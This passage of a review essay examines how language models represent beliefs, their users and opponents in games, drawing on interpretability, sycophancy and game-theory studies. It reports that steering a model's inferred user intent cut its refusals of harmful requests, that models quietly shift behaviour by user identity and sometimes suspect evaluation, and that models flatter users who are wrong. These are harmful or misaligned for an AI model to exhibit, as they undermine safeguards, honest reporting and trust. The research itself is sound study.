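Still, no single component represents "Carol believes the cup is blue". The model keeps the colour in a general-purpose slot and selects whose version to report when asked. This is compatible with functionalism, since a state spread over two places can play one causal role. A more serious difficulty is that the arrangement may not be specific to minds. A companion paper reports that models treat fiction, counterfactuals and pictures in the same way. A model might then handle "Anna thinks the cup is blue" much as it handles "in the painting, the cup is blue",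 even though a painting has no beliefs.

Their tests of nested beliefs bear on whether models go beyond registrations, which don't nest. In one test, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the question is what Anna thinks Ben thinks. Qwen2.5-7B got 9% right before instruction training and 94% after. But "blue" is also the answer to what Ben thinks, so a model that ignored Anna would pass. In a further test, the two questions had different answers, and the nested belief had its own router. They could run this test on only one model and describe the result as preliminary.

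### Heads that report what James believes

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, claim to have found "belief heads" and watched them form. The finding is a case study from Mechanist, a system of AI agents that plans and runs experiments on other AI models. In the example prompt, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it was in New Jersey. The model under study then completes a sentence about either where James thinks the final is or where it really is. Mechanist ranked attention heads by how strongly they affected each kind of answer, then switched off the top ones.

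In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head in layer 4 reduced correct answers about the stated belief from 86% to 34%, while 71% of answers about reality were still correct. Switching off three later heads reduced correct answers about reality from 78% to 21% and raised those about belief to 100%. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so in both cases the model mostly gave the other answer on the questions it got worse at. Its general text prediction hardly changed, and switching off randomly chosen heads had little effect.

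The system then repeated the experiment on copies of Pythia-1B saved during pretraining. The model was already good at reporting stated beliefs after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, but it learned to keep to the facts more gradually. The heads became more important to each ability as it improved.

These heads clearly affect the answers, but calling the one in layer 4 a "belief head" overstates what it does. Los Angeles is the only candidate city in the prompt, so copying it is enough to give James's belief. Having only one candidate can make belief questions much easier. On Steele and colleagues' nested-belief questions, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the text contained one colour and 28% when it contained two. Pythia models also stayed at chance on Rivière and colleagues' stories about David and the wine, even with 12 billion parameters, so the head in a 1-billion-parameter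 version is unlikely to infer what people believe from what they saw. In the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the corresponding head is in the first layer, where the model has processed little beyond individual words.

The heads that protect the factual answer may be more interesting, because copying can't explain them. They also generalise across subjects to some extent. The system trained a small classifier to recognise the type of question and strengthened the matching heads. On facts it had not used before, including some from medicine and astronomy, this raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. A hint in the prompt raised accuracy by at most 3.1 points.

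### Do other abilities depend on the same units?

A model with a general representation of mental states should use it for more than false-belief questions. Understanding irony or a polite refusal, for example, often requires working out what the speaker wants. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether theory of mind and this kind of understanding, called pragmatic reasoning, share internal mechanisms.

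Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task was moderately correlated ($r = 0.68$). Better models could just be better at both, so the researchers also intervened in 20 models from four families. They adapted a brain-imaging method that compares activity during similar tasks that do and don't involve mental states. One set of stories was about people with false beliefs, and the control set was about things like printed bus schedules that had gone out of date. The researchers found the units that responded most differently to the two sets, up to 1% of the model, and set them to zero. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units that responded least differently.

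Removing the theory-of-mind units reduced performance on both theory-of-mind and pragmatic reasoning tasks, with estimated effects of 0.25 and 0.30 (regression coefficients, not percentage points). These reductions were reliably larger than those from removing the comparison units, but only by 0.06 and 0.07. If the estimates are on the same scale, as they appear to be, removing the supposedly irrelevant comparison units reduced performance about three quarters as much.

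The researchers also expected pragmatic reasoning to suffer more than grammar and basic sentence understanding, but they couldn't show a reliable difference. The results also depended on how they chose the units. Units chosen using stories about false beliefs and economic games had the predicted effects. Units chosen using stories about what speakers intended did not, although those stories seem closest to pragmatic reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

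Removing the units identified using the false-belief and game stories also reduced performance on entity tracking, such as following which object is in which box, about as much as it did on the social tasks. So the shared mechanisms may include the kind of record-keeping that Prakash and colleagues found, which a model could reuse in many tasks without having a general understanding of minds.

### From stories to negotiations

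Most of these experiments used short stories built from templates, which allows controlled comparisons but leaves unclear whether the same mechanisms operate in conversation. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) used longer dialogues, including negotiations over food, water and firewood. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dialogue, inserted the activations from one layer into a second copy of the model, and asked that copy what each negotiator believed, wanted and intended.

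The second copy of Llama did best with activations from early layers. For one negotiator's beliefs, its highest accuracy was only 25%, with activations from layer 2, and it fell to 9% with those from layer 24. Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mostly in their early layers. A simpler explanation is that early activations still contain most of the dialogue's wording, so the second copy can read it and make the inference itself. Any probe might infer the answer rather than find it in the activations, but the risk is greater here because the probe is a whole language model.

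Li and colleagues also describe a gap between what models can infer and what they do. In their example, a model correctly identifies firewood as what the other party wants, but then offers water. To try to close the gap, they train the early layers until the second copy answers questions about mental states correctly, and they report that this improves negotiation and persuasion. But training a model to represent a desire can't show that the original model already did so. A more direct test would be to change the represented desire in the original model from firewood to water and see whether the next offer changes too, which is the kind of intervention van Duijn and colleagues proposed for Hanabi.

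## What a chatbot represents about its user

The assistant advising the novice about her boiler might represent that she is about thirty, rents her flat and left school at eighteen. These facts make up a demographic profile, which the assistant can use to guess what people like her usually ask. It might also represent that she thinks the gas is off, or that she wants to avoid paying an engineer. That belief and that desire are mental states, and only representations of mental states could count as a theory of mind.

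A profile of the user can help an assistant infer their mental states. For example, a heating engineer probably knows what a thermocouple does. But an assistant can also use a profile without making such an inference. If it has learned to write short sentences for people with little schooling, it doesn't need to represent what any of them knows.

*Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a project that trains language models with simulated users, suggests what a full record of a user's mind would contain. Each simulated user keeps a report listing its long-term goal, its beliefs and values, what it wants from the next message, what it feels and why, any conflicting desires, and how much the last answer changed its trust in the assistant. An assistant talking to a real person would have to infer all this from the person's messages. Researchers who look inside chatbots have mostly searched for simpler information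 about users.

### Four traits on a dashboard

Much of this research starts from a 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues, described in Bajwa and Poesio's *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Chen's group trained linear probes on a chat version of Llama 2 to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. A dashboard beside the conversation displayed the results, and users could watch the model's representation of them change and alter it themselves. Participants found it easier to notice biased answers and felt more in control. However, all four traits are demographic characteristics rather than mental states such as beliefs or goals.

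Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) went beyond fixed traits in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They trained a decoder, itself a language model, to read another model's activations and report what that model had inferred about its user. In one example, the assistant infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears. Paranoia is closer to a mental state than age or income is. Like the second copy of Llama that read the negotiation dialogues, the decoder may be making the inference itself. But it also predicted how the assistant would behave after the researchers edited the assistant's activations, which would be surprising if the decoder reported only its own guesses.

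The activations of commercial models also contain information about the user's traits. A system described in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on the inner workings of its models, translates activations into ordinary sentences. When tested on three Claude models, it produced sentences that mentioned traits such as the user's gender, although its training did not directly reward faithful descriptions.

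### Thirteen questions and 128 numbers

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a single method for both reading and changing a chatbot's model of its user. "Belief" here refers to what the chatbot believes about the user.

The researchers first give a model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's intent is "good-faith" or "abusive". They vary the wording and the order of the options and average the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. They don't check the answers against the real user, because they want to measure how the model represents the user.

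Next, they run the model on the conversation without the questions and record its activations in one layer at the last token, a list $\mathbf{h}$ of 4,096 numbers. A trained matrix $\mathbf{A}$ compresses these into a user vector of 128 numbers:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{user}} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{h}$$

A second copy of the model then receives the questions but not the conversation. Another trained matrix, $\mathbf{B}$, expands the user vector and adds it to that copy's own activations $\mathbf{h}_S$:

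$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_S = \mathbf{h}_S + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{v}_{\text{user}}$$

Training adjusts only $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$, until the second copy's answers match those the model gave when it had access to the conversation. All of the second copy's information about the user comes through the 128 numbers. To change the model's representation of a user from male to female, for example, the researchers average the user vectors for each group, subtract the male average from the female average, and add the difference to the activations through $\mathbf{B}$.

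They did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The roughly 58,000 training and test texts came partly from real conversations and partly from prompts designed to make models break their rules. Holmov and colleagues divide their 13 attributes into socio-demographic and safety-related ones. For theory of mind, a different grouping is more useful:

| Kind of attribute | What the model was asked about the user |
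|---|---|
| Profile | Gender, continent, education, political orientation, income |
| Lasting habits and attitudes | Trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, style of interaction, sophistication of reasoning, preferred kind of evidence |
| Closer to a current mental state | Benign or adversarial intent; whether the user seeks truth, confirmation or to persuade; emotional state |

None of the 13 is a belief about a particular thing, such as whether the gas is off.

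Holmov and colleagues measured how well the edits worked by their flip rate, the percentage of the model's answers about an attribute that switched as intended. They compared editing the user vector with editing the raw activations using the same averaging, and with making random changes of equal size.

| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
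| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The gap between 78% and 21% shows that there is a compact way to write a user into Llama, which the model may or may not use on its own. It does not prove that the method found where Llama itself represents the user, because training had fitted $\mathbf{B}$ to change the answers to these same questions, and nothing had fitted the raw activations to do so. Effects on other behaviour are better evidence, and Holmov and colleagues give examples in which an edit changed the protagonist of a story or the film the model recommended.

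They also found reason for caution about earlier studies, which often introduced the user through artificial cues such as "I don't have much money". Probes trained on such cues were nearly perfect on similar sentences, with an F1 score of 0.99 for Llama. On ordinary conversations, where the target was the model's own judgement of the user, they scored 0.43, not far above the 0.34 expected by chance. A model may represent what users state about themselves quite differently from what it infers about them during a conversation.

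### Editing one attribute moves the others

Editing one user attribute in Llama flipped, on average, 37% of its answers about the other 12. An edit aimed at income therefore also changed four or five other answers about the user.

This leakage weakens the claim that the method isolates individual beliefs about the user. If Llama recommends cheaper hotels after an edit to income, the cause could be income, education, continent or a combination of these. The leakage does not refute the broader claim that the user vector affects the model's answers, since the targeted attribute still changed about twice as often as the others.

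Some leakage would be a good sign. Somebody who learns that a stranger is a surgeon should also revise their guess about the stranger's schooling, and a model whose 13 attributes never affected one another would lack a coherent picture of a person. Researchers could distinguish sensible inference from imprecise editing by comparing the leakage with how the attributes correlate in the model's unedited answers. If lowering income shifted education by as much as it usually differs between users the model classifies as poor and those it classifies as rich, the model would be drawing an inference. An average of 37% is compatible with either explanation.

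### The same request from a different sort of person

In the most important experiment, Holmov and colleagues gave Llama a standard set of harmful requests, and it refused 98% of them. When they shifted its inferred user intent from adversarial towards benign, without changing the text, it refused 62%. Editing the inferred gender instead lowered refusals to 87%, as did random changes. About 11 percentage points of the drop could therefore come from disturbing the model in any way, which leaves about 25 for the change in intent. The answers also became more specific, which matters because a model can stop refusing without giving a useful answer.

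Intent is the best candidate for a mental state among the 13 attributes, so this looks like an attribution that affects behavior as it would in a person. A locksmith who thinks a caller is a burglar won't help her, but he will help with the same lock once he thinks she lives there.

However, the direction the researchers edited wasn't specific to intent. In all three models, it was nearly the same as the directions from sceptical to trusting, from intolerant to tolerant of errors, and from hostile to conversational (the average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means identical). Each model may represent users on a single scale from bad customer to good customer. The training data could have encouraged this, because about half of the texts were attacks on the model and the rest were mostly ordinary chats.

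Without other information about the user, it would also be hard to tell whether a model's activations represent the user's intent to harm or the harmfulness of the request. Someone who asks how to build a bomb reveals something about their intent, but the request is dangerous whoever makes it. Holmov and colleagues found that a user's position on the intent scale predicted refusal with 88% accuracy across 390 prompts, which either interpretation would explain. A conversation in which a plainly malicious user goes on to ask for a pancake recipe would distinguish the two. If the direction represents the user's intent, the reading should stay high for the recipe.

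### Answers that change with the user's name

An assistant's picture of its user can also affect its behaviour without appearing in anything it writes. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code, a programming assistant that automatically receives the user's account email address. The study used 280 real and invented identities, including well-known actors, athletes and AI researchers, and unknown people with jobs at the same organisations as those researchers. Claude then did tasks unrelated to the user's identity, such as grading an answer or estimating its chance of solving a hard problem.

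With famous AI researchers, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5 points less confident in its own behaviour and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results are not evidence about her. Of 24 models from various companies, 22 were also less confident with her than with ordinary users.

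Claude's reasoning rarely mentioned who the user was. A second model searched the reasoning from 14,066 trials and found such references in only 118, or 0.84%. It searched summaries, so the full reasoning might have mentioned the user more often. But Claude's confidence fell about as much when Zhong and colleagues switched reasoning off, so the fall doesn't depend on written reasoning. Several older models mentioned the user's identity more often. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning texts, compared with under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models.

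A similar gap appears in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), which simulates an assistant that picks up its user's opinions from emails, notes and browsing history. The assistant sometimes adopts one of these opinions in its answer without saying so in its reasoning. The paper warns against reading this as deliberate concealment.

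These results show that a user's recognised identity affects the model's answers, but recognising an identity does not require attributing a mental state. Askell's name presumably appears in many texts about testing AI systems, and the model may hedge when the name appears, just as OLMo 2 favoured the old location after the word "thinks". Zhong and colleagues found a different pattern when they described an unknown user whose job was to test Claude for misaligned behaviour. For some of these users, Claude mentioned in nearly half its responses that it might be being evaluated, and switching off its reasoning weakened the effect on its answers much more than it did for famous names. The stated job seems to prompt Claude to attribute a purpose to the user ("She is probably testing me"), whereas a famous name can change the answer without that thought.

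### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Sycophancy, the tendency to defer to what a user says she believes, seems at first to require tracking beliefs. To side with the user against the facts, a model needs some internal state that matches the user's view rather than the facts. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user reveals a belief, preference or view of herself, the reply moves towards it, and the reply becomes less truthful or less well supported as a result. Neither warmth alone nor agreeing out of ignorance counts. To exclude the latter, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examines only questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion.

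But a simple rule could produce the same behaviour. If a user writes "I believe the right answer is B", a model could make "B" more likely just because the letter follows those words, treating the user's opinion as a phrase to match.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that fits this rule. They gave seven models of about seven billion parameters multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with prompts in which the user stated a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made almost no difference, changing the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for users of different claimed expertise largely overlapped. The models also chose the wrong answer less often when the prompt used "They believe" instead of "I believe".

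If the models had treated the opinion as evidence from someone who might know better, the professor should have swayed them more, so the result argues against that kind of attribution but not every kind. An assistant trained to please its user would have as much reason to agree with a beginner as with a professor, and more reason to agree with its user than with absent third parties. A rule tied to the words "I believe" predicts the same results, so the experiment can't distinguish pleasing the user from matching those words. It also included plain pretrained models such as Pythia 6.9B, which have no training in pleasing anyone and may just have copied the only answer singled out in the prompt, as Pythia's "belief head" does.

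The finding about expertise is disputed too. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* reports that the user's apparent education does matter. One reader replied that this is reasonable, because a programming assistant should back down more readily for a good programmer than for someone who knows nothing about programming. The results may be compatible if models respond to signs of education in how a user writes but ignore a direct statement of it. That would fit the difference Holmov and colleagues found between stated and inferred traits.

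Researchers who use probes to look for sycophancy face the same ambiguity, because a probe may detect agreement of any kind. Bajwa and Poesio therefore made sure that 29% of their examples without sycophancy showed a model agreeing with a user who was right. A probe that had only learned to recognise agreement would wrongly label those examples sycophantic.

### What the user seems to want

A chatbot needs little insight into a user to defer to their wrong answer in a quiz, but it may need more to flatter them when giving personal advice. A user who asks "Was I wrong to ignore my sister's call?" hasn't stated an opinion for the model to copy. To decide whether to comfort or criticise them, the model needs some indication of what they want.

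Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models what they assumed about such users and found that "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in their answers. They also had models score each user on nine points, including whether the user wanted emotional support, wanted information, or was right. The higher a model scored the wish for emotional support, the more its next reply validated the user's feelings ($\rho = 0.62$ on average). However, the models had just written down their assumptions, so they may have replied that way to be consistent with them.

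The steering experiment avoids that problem. The researchers trained probes on the activations of two Llama models to predict the scores, then steered the models along the probes' directions. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted support or validation made the replies more validating, and strengthening the assumption that she wanted information made them less so. Contrary to expectation, strengthening the assumption that she wanted objectivity made the replies more evasive.

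This is closer to a mental-state attribution than a demographic profile is, because wanting reassurance is a desire and the model's representation of that desire affects the reply. The attribution can also be wrong. When Cheng and colleagues asked people about questions written to invite reassurance, 94% of one group thought the asker wanted emotional support or encouragement from another person, but only 58% of another group would mainly expect it from an AI. The models still scored such users high on seeking validation. The comparison is imperfect because one group judged what somebody else wanted and the other what they themselves would expect, but a second study with matching instructions also found that people look to AI more for information and practical help. A mistaken attribution that leads to a correspondingly mistaken reply meets the causal-role standard.

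Still, Cheng and colleagues warn that their directions may capture features of the wording. They trained some probes to predict GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores from Llama's activations, and on the larger Llama these probes did nearly as well as those trained on Llama's own scores. A probe that can predict Gemini's scores this way is probably detecting something in the message that both models respond to, such as distressed language. Steering Llama towards distress might produce comforting replies even if Llama has no representation of what the user wants.

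*Social Priors* (2026) repeated part of the study on one model and four versions of it that had been told different things about what AI users are like. Assuming a need for emotional support still correlated with validating the user in the original model, though more weakly ($r = 0.31$), and in three of the versions. The correlation disappeared in the version told that users are antisocial ($r = -0.02$), where the best predictor of validation was how far the model thought the user was right. So the same inferred need can have different effects depending on what else the model assumes about people, which we would not expect if distressed words directly triggered comforting ones.

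Steering had little effect on factual sycophancy, the kind Wang and colleagues studied. Deferring to a wrong quiz answer and soothing an anxious user are therefore probably different processes, and only soothing gives much reason to look for a mental state that the chatbot attributes to the user.

### Changing the picture during a conversation

People revise their impressions of each other as they talk. A language model uses the whole text at every step, so a new message can immediately change its representation of the user. How the model weighs the new message against earlier ones is an open question.

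*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports a small experiment with Llama-3.2-3B. In 48 artificial conversations, someone of a different age took over from the user after two messages without saying so. A probe's prediction of the user's age group switched to the new one within two turns on average, and immediately for adolescents. In another 48 conversations where the newcomer was announced, the prediction switched almost at once. When asked how old the user was, the model mostly answered "child", regardless of who was writing. A model's reports about its user may therefore differ widely from what a probe can detect, at least in a model this small.

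Such quick changes could count against a lasting model of the user. In the experiment, words such as "dinosaurs" and "candy" drove the reading that the user was a child. If a mother who has been discussing her mortgage asks which dinosaur was the biggest, an observer who keeps track of her will suppose she has a child at home, but a model that follows the latest vocabulary will represent her as a child. The experiment always changed the user, so it couldn't show whether the model was tracking the person or the words.

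Cheng and colleagues found that models' assessments of users changed gradually over long conversations. They had three models assess users in eight real transcripts, each with more than 500 exchanges, from six people who had been drawn into severe delusions by conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for wanting emotional support, company, validation and the like rose as the conversations went on, while Llama's fell, along with its scores for wanting information. The rise might be accurate, since these people may well have wanted more comfort as things got worse. Without an independent record of what they wanted, nobody can tell whether the scores reflected real changes in the users or drifted away from what they wanted.

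A transcript doesn't show what the user knew at each point in the conversation. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) points out that when a user mentions a new requirement late in a conversation, she may have changed her mind, remembered something, corrected a misunderstanding, or reacted to the last answer. *KnowSim* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating a user with a list of concepts, each marked by how well the user knows it. The simulated user cannot mention a concept it isn't aware of. After each exchange, the program updates the list, raising a concept by one level if the assistant explained it well. The experimenter therefore always knows what the simulated user knows and can check whether the assistant's explanations suit that level of knowledge. Unlike real users, however, the simulated user never forgets anything during a conversation.

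In one test, models did poorly at predicting when real users would give up on a conversation. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, showed models 735 real conversations one turn at a time and asked at each turn whether the user would now give up. All the users left after the eighth turn. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right turn in 10.7% of the conversations and GPT-5.4 in 3.9%, whereas choosing one of the eight turns at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. No model could score perfectly, because some people leave for reasons unrelated to the conversation. But losing patience is a change in what the user wants, and these models didn't detect when it happened.

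### A user's false belief

In the boiler case, the user herself holds a false belief, and models do worse on a user's beliefs than on other people's. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of 13,000 questions that includes both kinds. A question about a user's belief can be as simple as "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where the answer is yes even if p is false. On the paper's leaderboard, models averaged 80.7% on third persons' beliefs and 54.4% on the user's.

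The later journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), tested 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

The user had just stated the belief, so these models can't have missed it. A score of 14.4% is far worse than guessing, so R1 must have been answering consistently. The most likely explanation is that, because p is false, R1 denied that the user believed it, as an assistant trained to correct mistakes might. If so, R1 failed to distinguish the user's belief from the facts.

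The practical harm may be limited, because a novice who asks about her own belief and is told "the tap is open" still learns the important fact. The error would matter more for a tutor, who has to know which wrong idea a pupil holds before correcting it, or for an assistant that has to judge whether someone is about to act on a mistake. Newer models may do better on such direct questions, but repeating a stated belief, as in the story of Anna's cup, is weak evidence that a model uses it to predict what the user will do next.

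## Predicting humans and other AI systems in games

Strategic prediction means forecasting an agent whose choice depends on its forecast of you. In poker, for example, whether an opponent calls a bet depends on which hands they think the player would bet with. By contrast, when the boiler assistant predicts what the novice will do next, she is probably not trying to predict the assistant. Strategic prediction seems to need a theory of mind more than other prediction does, because the opponent's forecast is itself a mental state and may be wrong. But in many games, a player can do well without any insight into what the opponent expects.

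### Guessing what others will guess

In "guess two-thirds of the average", every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-k reasoning describes players by how many steps they think ahead. Level-0 players pick at random, so a crowd of them averages 50. A level-1 player expects such a crowd and picks two-thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player expects level-1 players and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. In general, a level-k player picks

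$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

which approaches 0 as k grows. If everybody picks 0, nobody can gain by changing their number alone, so this is the game's equilibrium.

Thinking further ahead doesn't always help, because winning depends on judging how far the other players will reason. Kim notes in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) that people most often guess around 22 to 33. If the average guess is 30, the winning number is 20, and a player who reasons all the way to 0 will lose to someone who stopped earlier.

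### Playing well without knowing the opponent

In ordinary Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with equal probability. This requires no information about the opponent, but it only breaks even on average, even against someone who always plays rock.

A best response to a model of the opponent can earn more than equilibrium play, but it can also earn less. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, play rock-paper-scissors against two programs that followed fixed rules. They changed the payoffs so that the equilibrium strategy was to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The first program repeated any winning move, and after losing with rock it played paper. The models finished 14.6 points ahead of it on average, and people finished 6.3 points ahead.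 The second program repeated any losing move, and after winning with rock it played scissors. People finished 24.7 points ahead of it on average, but the models finished 15.6 points behind. Under these payoffs, the equilibrium strategy ties on average with any opponent, so the models would have done better against the second program by ignoring its behaviour and playing that strategy.

Winning at poker is weak evidence that a program understands its human opponents, because poker programs have beaten professionals mainly by approximating equilibrium play. Libratus, developed by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, computed its strategy largely by playing against itself, then beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, nobody can beat an exact equilibrium strategy on average if the players take turns in each seat. The program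 can therefore profit from its opponents' mistakes without identifying which opponent makes which mistake. Their later program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables, where equilibrium play no longer carries that guarantee. The calculation assumes the same ideal opponent no matter who is playing.

### Twenty for people, zero for machines

In October 2025, Kim asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to imagine playing "guess two-thirds of the average". The prompt described the other players as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you", and each model answered each version 50 times. Twenty-one of the models guessed reliably lower against AI players than against humans. Across these 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI players. The table shows the median guesses of some of the 28 models.

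| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against AI models "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 14.4 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

Kim concludes that the 21 models are self-aware in a functional sense and rank themselves above other AI systems, and other AI systems above people. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AI systems is weak. Adding "like you" lowered the typical guess by only 1.15 points on average and left the median unchanged in 13 of the 21 models. A lower guess may also reflect a model's greater confidence that players like itself will follow the same argument to the end, rather than a belief that it reasons better.

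Nobody played the game, so the study can't show whether the guesses were good, but the published averages allow a rough check. If all 28 models had played one another with the guesses they gave for "other AI models", the average would have been about 8.6 and the winning number about 5.8. GPT-5's usual guess of 0 would have lost to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's usual guess of 5. If only the twelve models that typically guessed 0 against AI players had played, the winning number would have been about 1. Whether 0 is a good guess therefore depends on which AI systems are playing, and the prompt didn't include that information.

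### A stereotype or a model of minds?

A model that expects AI players to be more rational may not be modelling their minds. Kim calls that expectation a general stereotype, and bases the claim of self-awareness on the effect of the words "like you". A model's training text often associates computers with logic, and discussions of this game often mention 0 as the logical answer and the low twenties as a sensible guess against people. A model could therefore connect "AI" with 0 and "humans" with the low twenties without considering what any player expects. The wording of the prompts may have encouraged this. As printed, they say "other AI models", but Kim's summary of the results says "advanced AI models", which already suggests strong players.

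However, a player can use a stereotype and still model minds. Somebody who assumes that accountants are careful can work out what a careful accountant would believe about a particular invoice. The guess of 20 against people also fits such reasoning, since it is two-thirds of a plausible human average and lower than most people's guesses. The models may have reached 20 by this reasoning, or they may have reproduced advice about the game from their training data.

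A mixed group would help to tell these apart. Suppose half the players are people who will average 30, and the other half are AI players who know this and reason well. If each AI player picks $x$, the average is $(30 + x)/2$, and the best choice satisfies

$$x = \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{30 + x}{2}$$

which gives $x = 15$. A model that merely averaged its usual answers for the two groups would say 10. To reach 15, it has to allow for the AI players adjusting to what they expect of the people. Researchers could also describe the AI opponents as chatbots from 2022, or the humans as game theorists, and see whether the guesses move sensibly. Kim's three prompts didn't vary the opponents in these ways. They show that many models expect different play from people and from AI systems and choose accordingly, which a stereotype is enough to explain.

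### An opponent described in words or known from past moves

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) describes games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. In one, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly two less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly one less gets 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player asks for 68, a level-2 player asks for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. The unusual numbers also make it harder for a model to repeat a published solution.

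Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B faced opponents from level 0 to level 9. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the model received only 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation. A move counted as correct if it was exactly one level above the opponent's. The table gives the range of the four models' scores, using the least random records.

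| Game | Correct, opponent described | Correct, past moves only |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player version in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 points | 49–88% | 1–3% |

When given a description of the opponent, the models could usually reason to the required depth. Most failures came from taking the wrong number of steps, and few from choosing a wrong reply at any one step. Beyond level 4, Sonnet tended to stop one step short. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much worse at inferring an opponent's depth from its play.

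The study's scoring may explain a good part of the difference. In the division game, each player demands between 1 and 20 points. If the demands total 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. A level-1 player demands 19, so the study counts only 18 as correct against that player. But the published formula for the random variation implies that the level-1 opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time and often demands less. If it keeps playing that way, demanding 18 earns 5.9 points on average and demanding 15 earns 10.5. A model that learned this from the record and acted on it would be marked wrong. In the first game, the level-1 opponent asks for 68 about 96% of the time, so the scoring has little of this problem.

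A similar problem affects the result that looks most like a failure to act on a prediction. Against a level-9 opponent in the first game, the models correctly expected a request for 52, yet in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70 instead of 50. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 default. But the formula implies that this opponent asks for 52 only about three-quarters of the time, so asking for 50 earns 68.3 on average, while asking for 70 guarantees 70. The models may have accounted for the opponent's unreliability, or they may just have avoided an extreme choice. Either way, 70 was the better request if the opponent kept to its record.

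### When the opponent's strategy is hidden

*GenStrat* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new two-player card games with betting, so models can't have memorised their solutions. Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 of these games. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals or information about which opponent they faced. GPT-6 Astra did best, although its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error.

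The researchers could calculate equilibrium strategies for 27 of the games. Against an opponent playing these strategies, five leading models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. This shows that the leading models play soundly but, as with the poker programs, not that they understand any particular opponent.

In another experiment, three models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and the researchers ran these strategies as opponents. The prompt included the opponent's strategy in only some of the matches. Knowing the strategy raised a model's result by an average of 0.72 chips per game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). For five games, the researchers also calculated the best and worst possible replies and scored each model on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

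| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
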